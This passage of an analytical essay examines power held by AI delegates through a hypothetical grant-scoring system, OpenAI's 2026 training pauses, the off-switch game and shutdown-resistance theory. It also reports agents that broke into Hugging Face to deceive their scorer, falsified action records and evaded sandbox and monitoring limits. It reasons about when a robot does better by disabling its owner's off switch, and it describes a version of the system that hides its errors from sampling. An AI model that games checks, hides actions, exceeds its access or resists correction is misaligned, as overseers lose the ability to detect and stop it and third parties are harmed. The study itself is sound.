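At $6,000 a grant, version B's 300 wrong refusals cost households $1.8 million a year. If caseworkers would wrongly refuse 100 households, returning to them would save households $1.2 million a year. The city will switch back only if it values a dollar lost by a household at 75 cents or more of its own money. If it had kept the caseworkers in other jobs, it would not have to recruit, and 50 cents would be enough. The city now needs a stronger reason to switch back because it did not keep its caseworkers, even though the system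 and the contract have not changed.

Emerson equates power with the other party's dependence, so by his measure the system has gained power over the city. Version B can do nothing with that power, but the supplier could use it to raise its fee by nearly $900,000 a year before a city that cared only about its budget went back to caseworkers. Dependence on a delegate without interests can thus give power to someone who has interests.

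If a city keeps version B just to save money, the wrong refusals are its own choice. That is harder to say if nobody could take over for a year, because switching the system off would then spare 300 households a wrong refusal but deprive 5,700 others of a grant they would have received. Officials who care about the applicants might well leave it running, and they would be right to say they had little choice, although they created the situation themselves.

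The city may also be unable to switch the system off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends a system's authority to act for its principal, from shutting the system down, which ends its operation. A customer may be able to revoke the mandate when only the vendor can shut the system down. If the city revokes the mandate and tells its bank to ignore the system's decisions, the program can keep sending letters until the vendor stops it. If the vendor runs one program for forty cities, stopping it for one may leave the other thirty-nine without a grant scheme.

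### When several principals have to agree

A council is a single principal made up of several people, and it can withdraw authority only if enough of them agree. Suppose nine councillors each have an 80% chance of favouring withdrawal, independently of one another. Under majority rule, they would withdraw the system's authority 98% of the time. If the vote had to be unanimous, they would do so 13% of the time, even though the system and their opinions were the same.

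International organisations often work under rules closer to unanimity. Much of the European Commission's authority comes from treaties, which the member states can amend only if every one of them ratifies the change. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless all the members, including the winner, agree to reject it. Appointments to the organisation's appeals body also need consensus. The United States could not withdraw the body's authority alone, but it stopped the body from working by blocking new appointments until, in December 2019, too few of its members remained to hear an appeal.

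Governments also have milder remedies. Heldt and colleagues inferred slack at UN institutions from signs such as budget cuts, all of which leave the organisation's mandate in place. They looked for such measures, so their study can't show how often governments take authority back altogether. But it suggests that governments usually have options between full trust and dismissal. A city could similarly let its system keep approving grants while caseworkers decide every refusal. That would cost less than replacing the system, and would fix version B completely, since all its mistakes are refusals.

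Hawkins and colleagues point out that governments have told some international organisations to act independently, and have even given them the power to penalise member states. A government that wants others to trust a trade court has a reason to make its own withdrawal difficult. That difficulty serves the principals, so it would be odd to treat it as evidence that the court had escaped their control. For much the same reason, an opposition party could want an automated procurement system that ministers cannot switch off.

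### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice withdrew authority from its own AI systems and reported some of the drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters on tasks where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each task before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller ones continued.

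OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure, but it did say that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. A principal that wants to be able to withdraw authority in time has to devote computing to monitoring even in months when it never uses that ability.

The company also aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something of concern. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

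On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an alert came about 15 minutes later and that a human reviewer began work on it three minutes after that. The run should have stopped automatically, but Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it didn't, that there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, they took five times as long as allowed. OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, so the delay probably did little harm. Still, noticing the problem took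 much less time than stopping the run, as it might have at Knight if anyone had read the e-mails.

In other cases OpenAI was slow to notice. Mediafax reports that when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, staff had sometimes assumed that it had not got out, although it had contacted outside services. On 18 June an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, when a right to stop the agent could no longer prevent the intrusion. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian authorities said that the agent had not reached any individual's personal data.

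After the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the second pause in less than three months, and that the incident was the first OpenAI had reported since it tightened its controls in August. The company also said it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

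The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, following repairs and improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October. The models returned with less authority, because OpenAI decided to train them without internet access until it considered its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) repeated that policy and acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slowed the release of models.

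Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment, and they found previously unknown flaws, which it said it had fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

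The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw authority from its most capable systems and accept the disruption, at least for 11 days. It is weaker evidence about other principals. OpenAI had both the authority and the technical means to pause, and it paused training and internal work that no outside customer was waiting on. It also relied on AI agents to find out whether it was safe to start again, and it had said in August that it expected models to do most of its security work soon. A company that needs some of its AI agents to control the others may find a later pause much more disruptive.

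### A contract that nobody can recall

If losing the ability to withdraw authority were enough to hand over power, the clearest holders of power would be programs that no one can stop, such as some smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, and it runs automatically when a user prompts it. Its developers can make it immutable, after which nobody can alter or remove it.

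In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered Tornado Cash, a set of such programs that hides who is paying whom. A user pays a fixed sum of cryptocurrency, say 100 ether, into a pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can withdraw the same sum to a different account, so an observer can't connect the two payments unless hardly anyone else is using the pool. One plaintiff had used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort, and North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

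The developers could change the pool contracts until 2020, when they gave up that control in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. They later set up an organisation whose members could vote on some optional features of Tornado Cash, but not on the pools. When the US Treasury sanctioned the contracts in 2022, it could forbid Americans to use them but could not switch them off. The court held that the immutable contracts were not the "property" of a foreign national or entity, so the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The judges were interpreting a sanctions statute and did not ask whether the code held power over anyone.

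The contract seems not to hold power, although it can affect a user badly, since someone who loses the password loses the money and has nobody to appeal to. It only checks passwords, and its developers settled every answer it will ever give before they gave up control of it. Knight's faulty router was similar during the 45 minutes when nobody could stop it. It moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but it only repeated one instruction.

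Tornado Cash also undermines the idea that a grant nobody can withdraw must be a transfer. The developers lost control of the pools, and no one else acquired it. If anybody exercised power, it was the developers in 2020, much as the aunt continued to determine her nephew's schooling after her death.

The result would be different if the program had discretion. If the city put its repair fund into an immutable contract and let version B decide who received the money, B would each year refuse about half of the deserving households that write badly, under a rule that nobody had adopted. The council and the supplier could do nothing about it except set up another fund. The case that B held power over those households would be about as strong as it could be for a system without aims. So irrevocability matters a good deal, but only when the delegate has discretion.

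### A regent who can be dismissed

Some delegates hold power although their principal can dismiss them. When the nine-year-old Edward VI became king of England in 1547, the councillors who were to govern for him made his uncle, the Duke of Somerset, Lord Protector. Somerset governed England for more than two and a half years and invaded Scotland before the councillors removed him from office in October 1549. It would be strange to say that he had no power just because they could remove him.

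A defender of revocability can answer that the power was the council's all along and that Somerset only used it. This is partly right, since he could do only what the councillors would tolerate. But within that limit, policy followed his wishes, and they had to depose him to change it. Removing him was also difficult, as he took the king to Windsor Castle and called for armed support before he gave way.

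The right to dismiss a regent does much of its work without anyone using it. One who wants to stay in office considers what his council will tolerate, and gives up some of his plans before anyone objects. The same is true of the clerk who rejects thick files unread, as long as he values his job. Version B gives up nothing, because the prospect of dismissal has no effect on how it reads an application. (A system with an aim that dismissal would defeat might be as careful as a regent, or might act to prevent the dismissal.)

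When a delegate has no interests, the right to withdraw protects nobody until somebody exercises it, so delay matters more than it does with a human official. If the council announced in January that it would decide in December whether to keep its delegate, a human clerk would probably read his files with great care all year, while Version B would refuse another 300 households.

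## The ability to resist correction

The Duke of Somerset called for armed support when his council moved to dismiss him. Version B of the grant system, which marks down badly written applications, would not resist removal. The city might need ten months to remove it, but B would score applications the same way until its last day.

Resistance to correction is passive when withdrawing authority is merely hard, because of a contract, a lack of workers or a program that nobody can alter. It is active when the delegate changes its behaviour because it expects a correction. An observer can tell them apart by comparing the delegate's behaviour when a correction is coming with its behaviour at other times. Version B behaves the same in both cases. Version C hides contested files and moves them when staff start to sample the pile they are in.

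Extra effort by the principal works much better against passive resistance than against active resistance. If the city doubles its sample, it will notice version B's habit in about half the time. Suppose instead that the city is using version C and doubles its sample from 200 files to 400, and C reacts by hiding 270 of its 300 wrong refusals instead of 200. The closed pile then holds 30 wrong refusals among 9,730 files, and staff should find about one a year instead of two. Because they read twice as many files and find fewer mistakes, they may well conclude that the system has improved.

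Passive resistance can take control away from the principal without giving it to the delegate, as happened with Tornado Cash. Version C, by contrast, partly determines whether staff see a contested file. Active resistance is therefore much better evidence that the delegate has some power over its principal.

Researchers call AI systems that accept correction "corrigible". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) quotes a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. Version B resists nothing, but it is not corrigible by this definition, because if the program that draws the staff's sample broke down, B would carry on without it.

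### A robot that aims only at its owner's good

A machine can actively resist correction without any interest of its own, unlike Somerset, who wanted to keep his office. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple case. A robot's only aim is the good of a particular human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

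Suppose the robot is thinking of having an old tree cut down because it might fall on the house. If the owner would be glad to see it go, the action is worth +10 to her. If she loves the tree, it is worth −10. The robot puts the chance that she would be glad at 0.6. Acting at once is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner never makes a mistake, the tree comes down only when she wants it to, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot does best by leaving the decision to her.

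But she might make a mistake. Suppose that, with probability $p$, she misreads the message and presses the wrong button. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1-p) \times 10 - 0.4p \times 10 = 6 - 10p.$$

At $p = 0.4$ this equals 2, the value of acting at once. If she errs more often, the robot serves her better by not letting her decide.

The threshold depends on how sure the robot is. If it puts the chance that the action is good at $q$, with $q$ above one half, acting is worth $10(2q-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(q-p)$. Waiting is better only if $p$ is smaller than $1-q$, that is, if the owner is less likely to make a mistake than the robot is.

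| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 5% of the time | Waiting, if she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

A robot that is 60% sure its owner wants an action should wait for her decision if she errs 20% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should not wait even if she errs only 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more general results. If the human never errs, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, however confident it is. If the robot is certain what the human wants, it will wait only if she never errs. In their model, people err mostly when little is at stake, so a robot has more reason to wait over large decisions than it would with the constant error rates used here.

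"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool as a robot that should not defer. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Most people would agree, so a designer can't simply forbid machines ever to override a human, and this makes the general problem harder.

The robot may also misjudge how often the owner errs. Suppose she errs 10% of the time, but the robot estimates 50%. It disables the switch and cuts the tree down, which is worth 2 on average, when waiting would have been worth 5. Since it no longer asks her, it also stops collecting the evidence that would have corrected its estimate.

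Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with economists' models of principals and agents. They write that their model has no *inherent* misalignment between the human and the robot, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify in advance an objective that produces the right behaviour in every situation. Yet a robot that disables its owner's off switch produces agency slack. If the owner really errs half the time, this slack leaves her better off, with 2 instead of 1, but she still loses the decision about her tree.

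One proposed remedy is to build machines that are suitably uncertain about their objectives. Too little uncertainty makes a robot difficult to correct, but too much makes it ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it had another way to learn this, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide whether to act, leaving her unable to turn it off in the meantime.

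### Goals as reasons to stay on

The off-switch game concerns one decision, but a broader argument holds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a machine otherwise indifferent between life and death is likely to have self-preservation as a subgoal, because it must avoid dying whenever dying would prevent it from reaching its goal. Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game, summarised this by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 to a list of "instrumental values", which would help agents with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

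If this is right, a system without self-interest could behave much as a selfish one would. The coffee robot doesn't value its own existence, but it could still resist being unplugged, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

The argument depends a good deal on the system's goal. Version C aims to keep the number of its reversed decisions low. Once switched off, it would make no more decisions, and only its past refusals could still be reversed. So C has a reason to keep its files from the staff, but it may have no reason to avoid being switched off. If it aimed instead to have as many of its decisions as possible survive review, it would have a reason to keep running indefinitely.

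A theorem that Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 covers both cases. As Thorstad describes it, an agent can prevent somebody from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

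Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it tells us much about a system that people have asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has picked up in the street but drops it when he tells it to. His command changes the dog's preference.

A request can change a machine's preference by changing what it expects. Suppose a system values a finished job at +10 and a disaster at −1,000, and estimates the chance of disaster at 0.1%. Continuing is worth about 9, so it prefers to continue. If its operators tell it to stop, it may reasonably conclude that they have seen something it has not. If it then raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, and it stops without any desire to obey. This works only if the system treats the request as good evidence, so the same difficulty arises as with the tree. A system that expects its operators' alarms to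 be usually false will revise its estimate much less.

Thorstad also objects to the broader argument. Staying on may help with one of a system's goals and conflict with others, such as respecting what people want, so we can't infer how it will behave without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. He is mainly concerned with whether machines would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, and points out that a catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals. This is a strong objection to the claim that having goals normally leads to resistance, but it is less reassuring for a city, whose system could resist correction over repair grants without threatening anybody's survival.

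Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, have tried to remove the motive to resist shutdown. They trained simple agents in a small simulated world to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, while still collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad replies that these agents choose at random between short and long runs even when the long one would yield far more. If he is right, making the agents indifferent to shutdown also made them worse at their task.

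In tests from 2025 and 2026, some AI models acted against their own shutdown or replacement. Thorstad objects that the best-known shutdown test told models to finish a task without making the request to stop clear, and that clearer instructions removed much or all of the effect. This objection weakens the claim that the models want to survive more than the claim that they resist shutdown. A model that keeps working because somebody told it to finish is still resisting, as an over-literal employee might, even if it has no interest of its own.

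### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

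According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board were among the 198 (of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack gave the agents administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and some of its private data.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they expected the program that scored their work to check how they had obtained those answers, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and then deceive it. METR concluded that this seemed to be the main reason for the attack, more than stealing answers. In METR's analysis, an AI model classified 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as interested in the scorer and 89 as hoping to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, but METR had no time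 to check these classifications in detail. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers, and OpenAI's August account still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers they had and received full marks, so the attack was an attempt to evade a correction that would not have happened.

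Self-interest is a poor explanation for much of the agents' behaviour. Some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs because the result would give the others information. One still had a very large computing budget when the others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded in its written reasoning, "Sacrifice rational." Omohundro's argument would lead one to expect almost the opposite, although many of these agents had already concluded that their own tasks were lost, so they had little to give up.

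The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their instructions. One agent noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others declined to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents METR studied put up a good deal of active resistance to automated checks. At least 20% of them showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale as far as METR could see. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. METR is cautious about this last finding because the records were too long to read by hand, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them.

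### How the incident ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. In the examples METR gives, the agents did not resist losing access. One told the others that its login no longer worked, and another thought the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

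This containment was only partial. Between 13 and 19 July, a period that METR's investigation did not cover, agents got further into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert on 19 July. It isolated the model mainly responsible, and the next day it connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen logins when OpenAI asked it to do so.

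Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team saw agents using a message board in late May. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, security staff rebuilt the affected software, which wiped the board. By 8 July agents had set up another.

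The agent that started the main new board seems to have come up with the idea on its own after hours of failing at its task, so this was probably not active resistance, though it looks like it. OpenAI had removed the board but not the tendency that produced it, so a fresh batch of agents in the same position did much the same thing. A tendency can resist correction in this way without the agents responding to the correction at all.

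For about two days, agents that no human was directing could read and alter parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. During that time they arguably met Lazar's conditions for holding power over it. They went unstopped because nobody with the means to stop them had connected the signs of what they were doing. Once Hugging Face acted, it did not need the agents' cooperation to stop them.

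### Holders whom nobody challenges

Many people hold power that they would never fight to keep. A football referee can send off a player and decide a championship. If the league replaces her before the next match, she steps aside. She still had power over the player, so the ability to resist one's principal cannot be necessary for power over other people.

The resistance in Weber's definition of power is that of the people subject to the power. In the referee's case, that means the player, who has to leave the pitch even if he objects. Whether the referee could defy the league is a separate matter.

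Suppose a king has two provinces, each under a governor, and is content with both governors. If he dismissed them, one would leave and the other would call out the garrison to keep his post. The farmers in the two provinces pay the same taxes and have the same chance of getting a tax reduced, so they have little reason to say that one governor has more power over them. But the king has a very good reason to say that the second governor has more power, because removing him would take force.

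The ability to resist correction therefore matters mainly for the relation between delegate and principal. Version B may hold power over applicants who write badly, but it has none over the city, because it won't change its behavior to resist the city's efforts to correct it. Version C has some power over the city, since it affects what the staff see.

An agent can hold this kind of power without ever using it, as the kindly master does in Pettit's example. Suppose the robot with the tree believes that its owner errs 10% of the time. It asks her about everything and always does what she decides. But it can disable the switch, and would do so if it came to believe that she erred 45% of the time. She has the last word only while the robot thinks well enough of her judgement, and she could not learn this from its daily behaviour.

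One reply is that the master might change on a whim, whereas the robot would change only on evidence about what is good for its owner. Most of us accept something similar from a doctor who would override a delirious patient. The doctor, however, has to satisfy colleagues and a court that the patient was delirious. On Pettit's view, the robot's motive would not be enough. The owner would be secure only if something other than the robot's own estimate kept it from the switch, for example if the switch were out of its reach.

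### Resistance without power

Passive resistance to correction is not sufficient for holding power. A lift that jams between floors for three hours, despite engineers' attempts to move it, seriously affects the passenger trapped inside, but nobody would say it has power over her. The same goes for a grant system that, after a fault, rejects every application for a week before anyone can stop it. It would turn away about 190 households, but it would not be making a decision about any of them, because every application would get the same answer.

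Actively resisting correction is not enough to hold power either. A mouse that learns to avoid each new trap actively resists removal. It gets food and may greatly frustrate the householder, but nobody has given it any decisions to make or has to ask it for anything.

Unlike the referee, the lift and the mouse do not hold a position in which their choices settle what happens to other people. If a delegate already holds such a position, active resistance makes its power harder to remove. How much harder depends on which part of the correction it can obstruct. A system that hides its mistakes keeps its principal from noticing them, one that persuades its principal to change their mind delays the decision to withdraw its power, and one that disables its off switch prevents the principal from stopping it.

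The agents at Hugging Face made detection slightly harder by falsifying some records, and in METR's examples they did nothing to resist being stopped. Version C also interferes only with detection. If a staff member read through the whole pile marked "awaiting documents", the city could remove C as quickly as it could remove B.
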